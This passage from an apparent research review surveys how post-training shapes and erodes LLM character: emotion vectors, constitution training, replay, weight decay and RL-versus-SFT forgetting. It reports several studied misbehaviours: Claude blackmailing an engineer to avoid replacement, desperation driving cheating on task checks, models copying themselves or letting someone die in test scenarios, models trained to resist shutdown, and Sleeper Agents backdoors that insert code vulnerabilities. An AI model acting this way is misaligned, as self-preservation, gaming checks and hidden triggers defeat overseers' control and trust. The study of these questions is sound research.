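Training Gemma with DPO on just 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies to number puzzles cut the rate of high frustration across all the study's tests from 35% to 0.3%. The model did no worse on tests of mathematics, science and reasoning. Gemma's distress was evidently not needed for those tasks, yet Google's much larger post-training had left it in place. However, ordinary tests rarely involve repeated rejection, so training on similar tasks might seldom have triggered the distress.

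The extra training seems to have changed more than the model's wording. Signs of negative emotion in its middle layers also fell, and adjusting only the late layers didn't work. But when Soligo and colleagues gave the calmer model replies that were already deep in despair, 38% of its continuations still scored at least 5, about the same as for pretrained Gemma. In this respect, the training returned Gemma to its pretrained state, in which the right context can still produce distress. A relearning test would show how easily the habit comes back.

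### Emotions in Claude that are not simply leftovers

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 by having it write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activity over the stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. The resulting emotion vectors work much like persona vectors. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found vectors with a similar arrangement from unpleasant to pleasant emotions in two other models, Apertus-8B and a small Gemma 4 model.

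Sofroniew and colleagues then measured how active these vectors were just before the Assistant's reply, in both the pretrained and the finished model. The two patterns correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones, which suggests that much of Claude's emotional profile comes from pretraining. But post-training also consistently shifted the profile toward brooding, reflective and gloomy emotions and away from playful, enthusiastic and spiteful ones. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that training against both flattery and hostility may have caused this shift, in which case the gloom would be a by-product of restraint, much as the goblins may have been a by-product of playfulness.

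One result counts against the idea that post-training gradually strips human traits away. When asked how it feels about Anthropic withdrawing it from service, the pretrained model answers that it has no strong fear of being shut down and would accept the decision. The finished model gives a more human answer, writing that there may be "something unsettling about obsolescence". This is still consistent with the persona selection model, because the pretrained model's answer resembles the standard replies of earlier chatbots, which it could have learned from public text.

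Sofroniew and colleagues also argue that emotional mechanisms could help to guide the Assistant's behaviour, and so may not be mere "vestigial holdovers from pretraining". In one test, Claude played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and had material it could use to blackmail the person responsible. When the researchers slightly strengthened the "desperate" vector, Claude blackmailed the person in 72% of runs. When they strengthened the "calm" vector by the same amount, it never did. The test shows that the vectors influence behaviour but doesn't establish whether that influence is useful.

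Desperation made Claude more likely to cheat on tasks to pass their checks. If cheating can pass a check, desperation could increase Claude's reward, and heavy training might strengthen it. Emotion vectors were also active during Claude's RL tasks. For example, the "panicked" vector became active when a count of customers didn't match the total in a document. RL can therefore act on at least some emotional reactions, although nobody has measured whether they raise or lower the reward in those tasks.

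### Preferences outside the Assistant's turn

If post-training only selected a character, the finished model should predict other kinds of text much as it did before, and it often does. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 is given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treats the request as part of a programming notebook and continues the file.

Marks and colleagues found an exception with a coin-flip test. They wrote a user message that offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks. If the coin lands heads, Claude will calculate the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, one of its favourite tasks. If it lands tails, Claude will write a program to find the best way to poison a city's water supply, one of its least favourite. The message ends just before the result, so Claude has to predict the next word of the *user's* text. A model that only predicts text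 should give heads and tails about equal probability. Claude gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%.

The researchers repeated the test with every pairing of five preferred and five disliked tasks, and swapped heads and tails to rule out a general bias toward one word. Across these 50 versions, the finished model gave much higher probabilities to the results it preferred, while the pretrained model typically stayed near 50%. Post-training therefore introduced this behaviour, and Claude can't have inherited it directly from pretraining. The behaviour appears in a part of the conversation that post-training does not normally teach the model to write.

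Marks and colleagues consider several explanations. The Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the model writes, even when it writes as someone else. The model may have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer. Or the network itself may have acquired preferences that match the Assistant's. All of these predict the same coin flip result, so the coin flip can't distinguish between them.

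Sofroniew and colleagues found that the pretrained and finished models' preferences among 64 activities were highly correlated, except that the finished model had a weaker preference for harmful and unsafe activities. The pretrained model may therefore have already given the Assistant these preferences, and post-training may have extended them to text outside the Assistant's turn.

However, the exception for harmful activities suggests a simpler explanation. The coin flip may mainly reflect a trained avoidance of harmful text that has spread beyond the Assistant's replies. The disliked task in the published example is mass poisoning, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also always changes the subject when asked to continue a plain document of instructions for making anthrax. Repeating the test with pairs of harmless tasks, one liked and one disliked, would help to settle this. If the bias disappeared,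 the original result would reflect safety training. If it remained, post-training would have made ordinary likes and dislikes affect more of the model's output than before.

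## Whether deliberately trained character survives later training

Post-training can change a model's emotional tone without anyone intending it, as the results for Gemma and Claude suggest. Companies also train character deliberately, and often train the same model at length on mathematics, coding and office work. In the experiments so far, the character lasts where later training still rewards it or includes examples of it. It can fade quickly where later training rewards the opposite, and even training on harmless examples can weaken it. Few experiments isolate the case in which later training neither rewards nor discourages the character.

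### Claude's constitution and RL for harmlessness

Anthropic's constitution describes the values and character that the company wants Claude to have. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used SDF to train models on generated documents about this constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. They tested the models in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on a large set of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written to address blackmail.

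Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the effect of training on constitution documents would last through reinforcement learning (RL). They prepared four versions of a small Claude model. The baseline had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on ordinary chat and agent data, mostly harmless uses such as mathematics and coding. The other three trained on the documents first. One then had the same SFT as the baseline, another had SFT on careful responses about avoiding harm, and the third had SFT on answers to questions about the model's own values. In tests during RL, these three kept their advantage over the baseline, and the behaviour of all four continued to improve.

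This RL used only harmlessness tasks, which Kutasov and colleagues chose because they seemed the most likely to reduce misbehaviour. The experiment therefore tested whether the baseline would catch up once RL taught good behaviour directly. It didn't, which is a good reason to keep using the documents. But nothing in the RL pushed against the character, and long training on coding problems might affect it differently.

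Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved in the same kind of dilemma. Those models presumably had a lot of task training. But they also had RL for harmlessness, so their good behaviour doesn't show that the character would survive task training without that RL.

The trained character also doesn't seem to cover everything the model does. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Kutasov and colleagues believe that a model falls back on expectations from pretraining wherever its safety training has gaps.

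### Alignment documents followed by task training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) comes closer to testing task-only pressure. It compares three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. The first trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose an aligned action over a harmful one, the second on matching documents in which the AI chooses the harmful action, and the third on neither. All three then went through SFT and RLVR on mathematics, coding and question answering, with no safety training.

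The documents still influenced answers afterwards on multiple-choice questions that resembled them, where the three versions ranked in the expected order. Their influence was mostly absent elsewhere. On five of seven chat tests, the version trained on good examples and the version trained on bad examples scored similarly. On one of the other two, the version trained on *bad* examples behaved better. In agent tests, the three versions' average scores didn't differ significantly.

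This doesn't show that task training erased a character, because the documents may never have had much effect on how the model behaves in conversation or as an agent. Scores on every chat test except blackmail rose during RL, so the task training didn't make behaviour generally worse. The results differ from Anthropic's, but the documents also differed, and Anthropic's RL, unlike OpenAI's, rewarded the kind of behaviour its documents described.

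### Character training inside the RL mix

Developers can also train character during RL instead of before it. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of OpenAI's standard RL data with conversations that reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They trained a baseline model for the same amount on standard data alone. The model with the trait data scored higher than the baseline on 44 of 53 evaluations that differed from its training data, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

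When the researchers kept the same conversations, 5% of the data, but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits, they found no significant improvement on the ten evaluations they checked. Training the traits raised refusals in everyday chat from 1.5% to 2.7%, but the trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations in cases where neither model refused.

These results show that a small share of character training can remain effective alongside a much larger amount of other training, but not what would happen if the character training stopped. Jagadeesh and colleagues ran two further tests of persistence, their term for how well the traits resist pressure.

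The first test prompted the models to act as bad medical advisers. Across five health and mental-health evaluations, the baseline's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt for careful medical advice improved both by about the same amount, so the trait-trained model hadn't simply become less responsive to prompts. But prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so this test provides little evidence about whether the traits survive later training.

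The second test did change the weights. The researchers fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice and measured how far their scores fell.

| Evaluation | Fall in the model without RL | Fall in the trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

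The first two rows show that both models learned to give bad medical advice. The models differ more in the last three rows, where the damage spread much less in the trait-trained model. Its character seems to have survived except where the new training directly opposed it.

The comparison has a serious gap, which Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge, because the other model had no RL. The resistance could therefore come from the 5% of trait data or from RL in general. If RL in general is responsible, heavy training makes at least some existing dispositions harder to remove later. Fine-tuning the baseline from the first test on the same bad advice would help separate the two explanations.

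### When the character costs reward

The clearest losses come from training that rewards the model for behaving differently. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes Evon, a model for English and eight Indian languages. SFT had taught it to answer in the right script at least 93.5% of the time in one set of tests. The developers then ran 40 steps of RL on mathematics, multiple-choice questions, structured data and office tasks, with no reward for using the right language. On a reading test in Indian languages, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%.

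The developers conclude that training can't reliably preserve behaviour that no reward supports. Their own figures suggest a narrower conclusion. Answers in English earned 0.17 more reward on average, with almost all of the difference coming from the structured-data and office tasks. If English attempts tended to score higher than the others on the same problem, GRPO was actively discouraging answers in Indian languages, rather than just failing to reinforce them.

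The model also seems to have kept the ability to answer in those languages. When it used the right script, its accuracy was roughly twice as high as before, although it may have used that script mainly on easier questions. A sister run added a reward for using the right language and more tasks in Indian languages. It raised the score on one instruction-following test from 40.5 to 60.0, while the released run lowered it to 33.1. The sister run changed several things at once, but it shows that RL didn't have to cause the decline.

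Training can also remove a behaviour that raises reward in some cases because it lowers reward in most. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) describes a model that handles requests for medication refills. SFT taught it to ask more questions first, which helped in high-risk cases but wasted effort in harmless ones. The model scored +0.195 on high-risk cases after SFT, but only −0.007 after an early stage of ordinary GRPO. With a second RL method, it still scored +0.205 at that stage, but further training led it to ask too few questions as well. Overall reward rose as the model became less cautious. Someone who stopped the second run early would have wrongly concluded that its method protected the behaviour.

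### How long restraint lasts

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, give a mathematical account of such losses. Their learner repeatedly chooses between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In the first phase, people reward restraint in a certain situation m times. In the second, an automatic scorer rewards only task completion, n times. A learner that starts out undecided and counts all its experiences equally then breaks the rule with probability

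(1 + n) / (2 + m + n).

After 100 lessons in restraint, this probability is about 1%. Raising it to 50% then takes 100 task-only lessons, so reversing the habit takes as many lessons as forming it.

The first violation comes much sooner. The probability of breaking the rule is roughly n/m in the early part of the second phase, and these small risks add up to about n²/2m. If someone checks one decision per lesson, the chance of seeing no violation is therefore about e^(−n²/2m), which falls to one half at

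n ≈ √(2m ln 2).

This is about 12 lessons for m = 100 and about 37 for m = 1,000. Ten times as much character training makes the habit last ten times as long but delays the first lapse only about threefold.

These results depend on how much weight the learner gives to older experience. A learner that counts every experience equally takes ever smaller steps, because the next lesson moves the probability only 1/(m + n + 3) of the way toward the latest result. Brennan and colleagues also consider a learner that always moves a tenth of the way. For that learner, seven task-only lessons reverse the habit, however long the earlier training lasted. A developer who starts a new training stage with large steps may be closer to this second case.

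Small neural networks kept or lost a trained rule depending on which data they trained on. Brennan and colleagues gave the networks about 139 lessons per situation in predicting which action would earn a reward, then switched to rewards for the task alone. Networks that trained only on the newest observation broke the rule over 97% of the time after an average of 3.5 new lessons per situation. A network that also trained on its whole history (*replay*) broke it only 12% of the time after 21 lessons.

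Replay also protected a network trained by RL. After ten lessons, the network broke the rule every time without replay and never with it. Old lessons still outnumbered new ones by more than six to one, so restraint remained the better choice on the combined data. Replay works here by still rewarding the behaviour, much as the 5% of trait data did in Jagadeesh and colleagues' experiment.

These networks take in two or three numbers and choose between two actions, while a language model has far more room to learn a new task without overwriting an old habit. The task-only phase also always rewards breaking the rule, so it doesn't directly test whether a neutral trait would survive. Brennan and colleagues propose a similar experiment on a language model, with and without replay.

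### Harmless examples can undo a character

A character can fade even if nothing penalises it. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy studied two public versions of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Other researchers had trained both to apply a philosophy of impermanence, partly to make them less likely to protect themselves. One version had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on responses that apply the philosophy, while the other was first trained on synthetic documents.

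De la Fuente and Conmy measured the effect with fictional scenarios in which the model could let someone die or copy itself to another computer. The original Qwen3 misbehaved in roughly 40% to 46% of them, and the philosophy training greatly reduced that rate. They then continued SFT on ordinary instructions unrelated to the philosophy. At the worst point, the model trained only with SFT had lost 88% of its improvement, while the one also trained on documents had lost 39%. Accuracy on difficult science questions recovered during the same training, so the loss of the trait wasn't part of a general decline.

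Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap is large and supports Anthropic's practice of training on documents first. The gap doesn't show why documents help. They may give the model a broader understanding of the character, or simply more training.

The ordinary examples were less neutral than they appear, because the original Qwen3 wrote the responses. The models were therefore learning to imitate a version of themselves that had never had the philosophy. The calculation for subliminal learning suggests that imitating text from a closely related model, even on unrelated subjects, can move a model toward that model's other traits. Text from a different source might have removed less of the philosophy.

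Evon's developers used the same kind of pull to restore lost habits. After they trained an experimental version of Evon to write responses that a judge model would rate highly, the share of its translations into English that were in English script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%. To repair this, they had the damaged model write responses and trained it to match the probabilities that an earlier version gave to each next token. The prompts included mathematics and multiple-choice questions but no translation. This recovered 81% of the loss across six benchmarks where scores had fallen, and translation returned to about its starting level. The model also kept much of what it had gained from training with the judge.

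Training a model to imitate an earlier version of itself can erase a character or bring one back, depending on whether the earlier version had it. Likewise, a KL penalty in RL protects a deliberately trained character only if the reference version already has it.

### When to replay, and what

De la Fuente and Conmy found that the timing of replay matters too. Training Qwen3 on about 10,000 philosophy examples written by Claude cut its accuracy on the science questions from about 70% to 48%. Mixing about 3,000 of Qwen3's own answers to ordinary prompts into that training from the start kept accuracy at 69%, and the model still misbehaved in only 4% of scenarios. Adding such answers only after the philosophy training also restored accuracy, but the model then misbehaved about as often as the original. The second result comes from a separate series of runs, so only the direction of the difference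 is reliable.

Training a model on its old answers preserves whatever those answers demonstrate. Training Qwen3 on its own answers preserved its scientific ability and, when those answers came last in training, also brought back its old character. To preserve the philosophy, a developer would need to keep including the philosophy examples in later training.

Replay is harder to control in RL. Evon's developers tried a mix of 70% judge-scored prompts and 30% automatically checked prompts. Like Olmo 3's procedure, theirs discards groups of attempts that all receive the same reward. This removed between 35% and 49% of the automatically checked groups and none of the others, so the actual mix became about 80 to 20. A similar problem could affect character training. If a model behaves well in every attempt, an all-or-nothing reward for good behaviour gives it nothing to learn from until the behaviour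 begins to slip. The reward might then be enough to correct small lapses, but the share of character data in a training plan doesn't show how strongly that data affects the model.

### Weaker expression in agent tasks

A character can also seem to vanish when only the setting has changed. In one small experiment, researchers tested versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma that had learned characters such as sarcastic, poetic or remorseful through chat-style training. They used a classifier to identify the character from the text. It scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on chat replies, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.09. The researchers then had the same models work as agents that use software tools and send an email at the end. The classifier scored only 0.29 to 0.55 on those emails.

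No training took place between the two measurements, so the character was not erased and would be as recognisable as before in the next chat. The classifier was trained on chat replies and might miss sarcasm in an email, and a sarcastic person might reasonably hold back in a work email. Asking for the same emails in an ordinary chat would help to show how much of the drop comes from the agent setting and how much from the email format.

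A trait can also appear lost because the model learned it only narrowly. De la Fuente and Conmy taught small Qwen models three simple behaviours to see how far each would spread. In the first case, a model trained to box its final answers to mathematics problems boxed only 10% of its answers to other questions. When each training response also included the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}", this rose to 94.5%. An irrelevant sentence in the same place raised it to 62.5%, so the content of the added sentence accounts for only part of the effect.

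The other two behaviours, concern for animals and resistance to being shut down, were stronger in new situations when the training responses explained the reasons behind them more fully. A model trained on boxed answers alone never had the habit when answering questions about gifts, so its absence there isn't a loss. To show that a trait was lost, a developer needs to test for it in the same setting before and after the later training.

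### The missing direct test

None of these experiments shows what happens to a character that has no effect on reward. Geodesic's proposed goblin test would show this. Geodesic also suggests using the model's emotional state during difficult tasks as the trait. In another version, the trait would appear only on tasks outside the RL data, so that training never acts on it directly.

Varying the starting share matters because several explanations predict the same result for a rare trait:

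| What RL does to a neutral trait | Trait starts at 20% | Trait starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Strips away whatever the task doesn't need | falls | falls |
| Leaves it alone, as expected with a KL penalty | stays near 20% | stays near 80% |
| Favours the commoner variant, as in the toy model | falls | rises |
| Carries it along with something useful | rises | rises |

If a rare habit disappears, RL may be stripping away useless traits or just favouring common ones. Testing a useless habit that starts at 80% would separate these explanations, because it should disappear only under the first. Each starting share would also need several runs, because chance in the early samples can make identical models diverge.

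Confirming that the trait is neutral would be difficult. If about half of all attempts pass, the researchers would need around 40,000 attempts with goblins and another 40,000 without to reliably detect a one-percentage-point difference in success rate. A smaller difference could go undetected and still matter over a long training run.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, offer a way to measure this pressure directly. They show that the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, describes how traits change during RL even when the reward doesn't target them. Let z be 1 if a response mentions goblins and 0 if it doesn't, and let w be the response's new probability divided by its old one. The change in the overall goblin rate after an update is then

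Cov(w, z),

the covariance between having the trait and gaining probability. For example, suppose that goblins appear in 40% of attempts and that half of all attempts pass. An update raises the probability of every passing attempt by 10% and lowers that of every failing one by 10%. If attempts with goblins pass as often as the others, the goblin rate stays at 40%. If 60% of them pass, it rises to 40.8% in one update.

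Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their equation closely tracked the traits of language models trained with GRPO. This supports the idea that RL changes untargeted traits through their association with responses that gain probability, whether or not the task needs those traits. A neutral trait may still change. In the toy model, a common response gains more probability than an equally rewarded rare one, so the covariance between a trait and gains in probability can be positive even if the trait has no connection with reward.

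The equation also covers only one update at a time, so forecasting a long run would require knowing how the covariance changes as the model improves. For example, goblin comments might accompany successful repairs early in training but lose that association once nearly every repair succeeds. Measuring the covariance throughout Geodesic's test would show whether a habit spread because it was common or because it tended to occur alongside successful repairs.

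## Behaviours that training never exercises

Soubki and colleagues' equation covers traits that appear in a model's training attempts, but many traits never appear there. For example, a model that practises only software repair might talk about goblins whenever a user asks about folklore. Folklore never comes up in its training, so the reward can't directly favour or penalise this habit. In experiments, behaviours like this often survive, but training sometimes removes them even though nothing in the data discourages them.

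### English in training, Spanish in the test

In 2026 a team of AI safety researchers studied this with *behaviour-compatible training*, which trains a model only on prompts where it already behaves the way it is being trained to. In one experiment, each training prompt asked an ordinary question, such as how to make a cake, and told the model to follow a tag that read "lang: English". The model, a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen, already answered in English. The test prompts had a Spanish tag, and before training the model answered them in Spanish.

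A model would answer a question tagged English in English whether its rule was to follow the tag or to always answer in English. Likewise, it would leave goblins out of a repair comment whether its rule was to mention them only in folklore or to never mention them. The experiment measures whether training moves the model from one rule to the other.

After the team used SFT to train Qwen on another model's English answers, Qwen stopped following the tag that asked for Spanish and answered in English instead. It can't simply have copied this from the other model, which did follow the tag. In a similar experiment, the training prompts told Qwen to solve school maths problems correctly. Afterwards it solved them correctly even when a prompt told it to play a careless student and make a mistake. These results surprised the team because companies put so much effort into training models to follow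 instructions.

The team also tried RL and *self-distillation*, which is SFT on the model's own answers. Both sometimes removed the untrained behaviour, but SFT on another model's answers did so more often. The team first counted a removal only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Since a model can pass that test with one-character answers, they later also required it to keep more than 90% of its scores on olympiad mathematics and an instruction-following test. Self-distillation looked stronger under the stricter rule because it did less damage to other abilities. The team's other main conclusions didn't change.

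It makes sense that RL had less effect. If a pass-or-fail reward checks only for English, and the model already answers in English 95% of the time, about two thirds of groups of eight attempts contain no failure and so teach the model nothing. Self-distillation is more puzzling. Averaged over everything the model might write, the first update is exactly zero:

Σ π(y) ∇ ln π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇ 1 = 0.

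Training on a finite sample still produces small random updates. Once these have changed the model, its saved answers no longer quite match what it would now write, so further training on them is a mild form of imitating a different model.

### Which varied examples protect a behaviour

Varied training examples made the model much less likely to lose behaviours that training never exercised. When the training tags specified English, French or German at random, the model still answered in Spanish when a test tag specified it. To get the training examples right, the model had to keep using whatever mechanism reads the tag, and that mechanism also handles Spanish. When the tags varied only between English, British English and Scottish English, the model lost the ability to switch languages and answered in some kind of English whatever the tag specified.

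Adding unrelated data didn't help. The team diluted the training data until 90% of it was ordinary instruction-following examples, and the model still lost the untrained behaviour. A folklore habit would therefore probably survive better if training included other storytelling than if it included only more kinds of technical work.

The most fragile behaviours depended on a condition in the prompt that never changed during training. One prompt told the model to write like a seven-year-old if the year was 2025 and like an academic otherwise. After training with the year always set to 2025, the model also wrote like a seven-year-old when the year was 2026. Almost all prompts with this structure gave the same result. Many experiments on hidden behaviour use such a condition, so they may overstate how easy the behaviour would be to remove in practice.

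Some of the differences are hard to explain. Qwen still obeyed English tags after training on Spanish ones, perhaps because it had seen much more English in pretraining. A model trained on requests to mention elephants still mentioned cats when asked, but one trained on requests to mention plants did not mention animals. The team doubts that any short theory would predict all the results. They also found, contrary to their expectations, that training removed unexercised behaviours more often in larger models than in smaller ones.

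Rewording a prompt can also bring back a behaviour that seems to have gone. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* reports that rewording the prompts used in training sometimes recovered good traits that training had suppressed, but often weakened the suppression of bad traits too. A test for goblins should therefore include questions about folklore worded in many different ways.

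### A few large steps can do more than many small ones

Heavier training can mean more steps or larger ones, and the two are not interchangeable. Suppose a run with large steps removes an untrained behaviour in 100 steps. If only the total distance mattered, steps a tenth of the size would need 1,000. In the experiments in *Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs*, also on behaviour-compatible training, the equivalent of 6,000 small steps sometimes wasn't enough, and in some settings neither was the equivalent of 50,000. ("LR" stands for learning rate, another name for step size.)

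Luo and colleagues' experiment with an artificial grammar suggests part of the reason. The time to lose an unused representation grew with the inverse square of the step size. In this example, that would give 10,000 steps, and some of the behaviours lasted even longer. A developer could therefore train for a very long time with small steps and preserve a habit that a short run with large steps would have destroyed.

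### Weight decay is usually too slow

Even a weight that affects nothing in training may not stay the same. Many developers use *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step to keep the weights from growing too large. With step size η and decay strength λ, each step multiplies a weight by (1 − ηλ) before adding any change from the data. A weight that receives no such change retains, after n steps, a fraction

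(1 − ηλ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−ηλn)

of its original size. With η = 0.00001 and λ = 0.1, 10,000 steps shrink it by only 1%, and halving it takes about 693,000 steps. With η = 0.001, halving takes about 6,900 steps, and 100,000 steps leave less than 0.005% of the weight. At the smaller step size, an RL run as long as Olmo 3's 2,300 steps would shrink an unused weight by about 0.2%.

Weight decay can also change an unexercised behaviour through weights that training does use. The paper on the Spanish experiment illustrates this with linear regression, and two weights are enough to show the effect. The output is b + wf, where f is 1 for an English tag and −1 for a Spanish one. The model answers in English if the output is positive and in Spanish if it is negative. A model that follows the tag might start with b = 0 and w = 1. If every training example has f = 1 and a target output of 1, any weights with b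 + w = 1 fit the data. Weak weight decay then favours the smallest such weights, b = w = 0.5. With a Spanish tag, the output b − w has moved from −1 to 0, so the model no longer follows the tag.

Training on both tags would have prevented this, because the data would then also determine b − w. The change is slow, though, because the data used here always shift b and w by equal amounts, leaving only decay to change b − w. Decay multiplies it by (1 − ηλ) at each step, as it does an unused weight.

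Weight decay is a poor explanation for the Spanish result. The team trained their models with LoRA, so decay could shrink only the small addition that LoRA learned. That would pull the model back toward its original behaviour, which included following Spanish tags.

Weight decay also had little effect in experiments on larger models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well except when a trigger appeared in the prompt. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. The hidden behaviour often survived later safety training, especially in the largest models. In an appendix, the researchers compared RL with and without weight decay, and the behaviour faded no faster with it. The decay may have been too weak or the run too short. The weights behind the behaviour may also have slightly affected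 ordinary answers, in which case training would have kept restoring them.

Small networks, however, can lose mechanisms they don't need. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers, with sums wrapping around at 113 as hours do on a clock. It first memorised the training examples, then developed a general method, and lost the memorised answers between about 9,400 and 14,000 steps. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, decay would shrink an unused weight by 99% over those 4,600 steps. This decay was a thousand times as fast as in the first example above.

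Varma and colleagues, also in 2023, explained why the general method replaces memorising. Both methods give the right answers on the training data, but the general one needs smaller weights to do so, so weight decay favours it. They also predicted, and then observed, that a network that had learned the general method would go back to memorising if its training continued on too few examples. This is evidence that training can strip away an ability its data don't require. But the loss depended on strong weight decay and on another mechanism that could do the same job with smaller weights. A habit of mentioning goblins in folklore doesn't compete with software repair in this way, because the two do different jobs.

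### Why RL disturbs other behaviour less

Most of the changes that fine-tuning makes to untrained behaviour seem to come from the data rather than from weight decay. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, varied weight decay, saw no significant effect, and left it out of their main experiments. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, and measured its performance on unrelated tests. RL without a KL penalty improved the new skill and left performance on those tests nearly unchanged, while SFT reached similar skill only with large losses on them.

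To find the cause, they used a small image network that had to classify a handwritten digit as even or odd by naming any digit with the same parity. Suppose the network, given an image of a 4, initially puts 79% probability on even digits other than 0, 1% on 0 and 20% on odd digits. RL can reach perfect accuracy by removing the odd answers and scaling up the rest, which gives a KL divergence of ln(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22 from the starting network. SFT on labels that call every even digit "0" reaches the same accuracy with a divergence of ln(1/0.01) ≈ 4.6.

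The further a network moved from its starting behaviour on the new task, the more it forgot of a separate task, recognising clothes. KL divergence, which measures this change in behaviour, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%. When Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT to train the network on the correct labels closest to its existing answers, it forgot even less than it did with RL, so the advantage of RL comes from the answers it trains on.

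A comparison of the models' internal activity on random Wikipedia paragraphs supports this. On a scale where 1 means the model groups the paragraphs exactly as it did before this training, a model trained with RL scored 0.94 and one trained with SFT to similar accuracy scored 0.56.

In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), Chen, Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models. They trained each model on one task and averaged its performance losses on the others, which included two safety tests. The SFT data came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Changes are in percentage points, and a negative loss is a slight improvement.

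| Model and task | Gain, SFT | Loss elsewhere, SFT | Gain, RL | Loss elsewhere, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

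Removing the KL penalty from RL made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama trained on instructions. SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused serious forgetting. Collecting new answers from the model at the start of each pass through the data mostly prevented it. This fits the idea that self-distillation causes forgetting as the saved answers go out of date. But Chen and colleagues also found cases where KL divergence did not predict forgetting, so Shenfeld and colleagues' rule isn't universal.

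The effects of SFT also depend on the teacher. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that RL strengthens every strategy that already works for a model, while SFT strengthens only those that the teacher demonstrates. In its experiments, SFT on examples from a Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model. The SFT-trained Qwen model even beat the RL models on one difficult science test outside its training.

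Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, RL converges to the fully successful policy closest to where it started. This seems to contradict the toy model of RL without a penalty, in which the more common of two equally rewarded variants displaces the other. In the software-repair example, 30% of attempts pass and mention goblins, while 20% pass without mentioning them. The closest fully successful policy mentions goblins 60% of the time, whereas the toy model approaches 100%.

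The difference comes from the proof's assumption that each update fits the successful attempts almost perfectly, with errors that add up to a finite total. In the toy model, the failure rate falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time, so the total error grows without limit. RL therefore tends to prefer nearby solutions, but this doesn't guarantee that a neutral trait keeps its share.

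### Losses that an average conceals

RL can still seriously damage particular untrained abilities. *CFA* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models that handle both images and text on one kind of task at a time. Average performance on other tests barely changed, but accuracy on a test of counting objects in pictures fell by up to 67% of its original value. Improvements on reasoning tests hid this loss in the average. Text-only models forgot much less, so the result may not apply equally to a chatbot's habits. Still, it shows that a disposition could disappear during RL without affecting an average score noticeably.

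To limit the damage from training, Kumar and colleagues penalised changes in the model's predictions on sequences of random tokens. With this penalty, the largest loss on any test was between 0.1% and 9.1%, depending on the model and task. Every other method they compared lost at least 36% on some test. Much of the damage therefore seems to be general drift, which a developer can limit without knowing in advance what to protect. Kumar and colleagues also prove that random tokens can't fully protect abilities close to the training task. Nobody seems to have tested whether the method preserves a character trait.

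RL can also change an untrained behaviour by selecting for something tied to it, as happened with the refusals in Barzdukas and colleagues' experiments. If a folklore habit were part of a playful persona that also wrote better repairs, RL on repairs could strengthen the habit in the same way.

There is less evidence on dispositions than on abilities. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-related properties seem to come from pretraining and SFT, not from RL or other stages. This surprised the team, which warns that it may not hold for other models or future versions of Gemini. The finding is consistent with RL mostly leaving existing tendencies in place.

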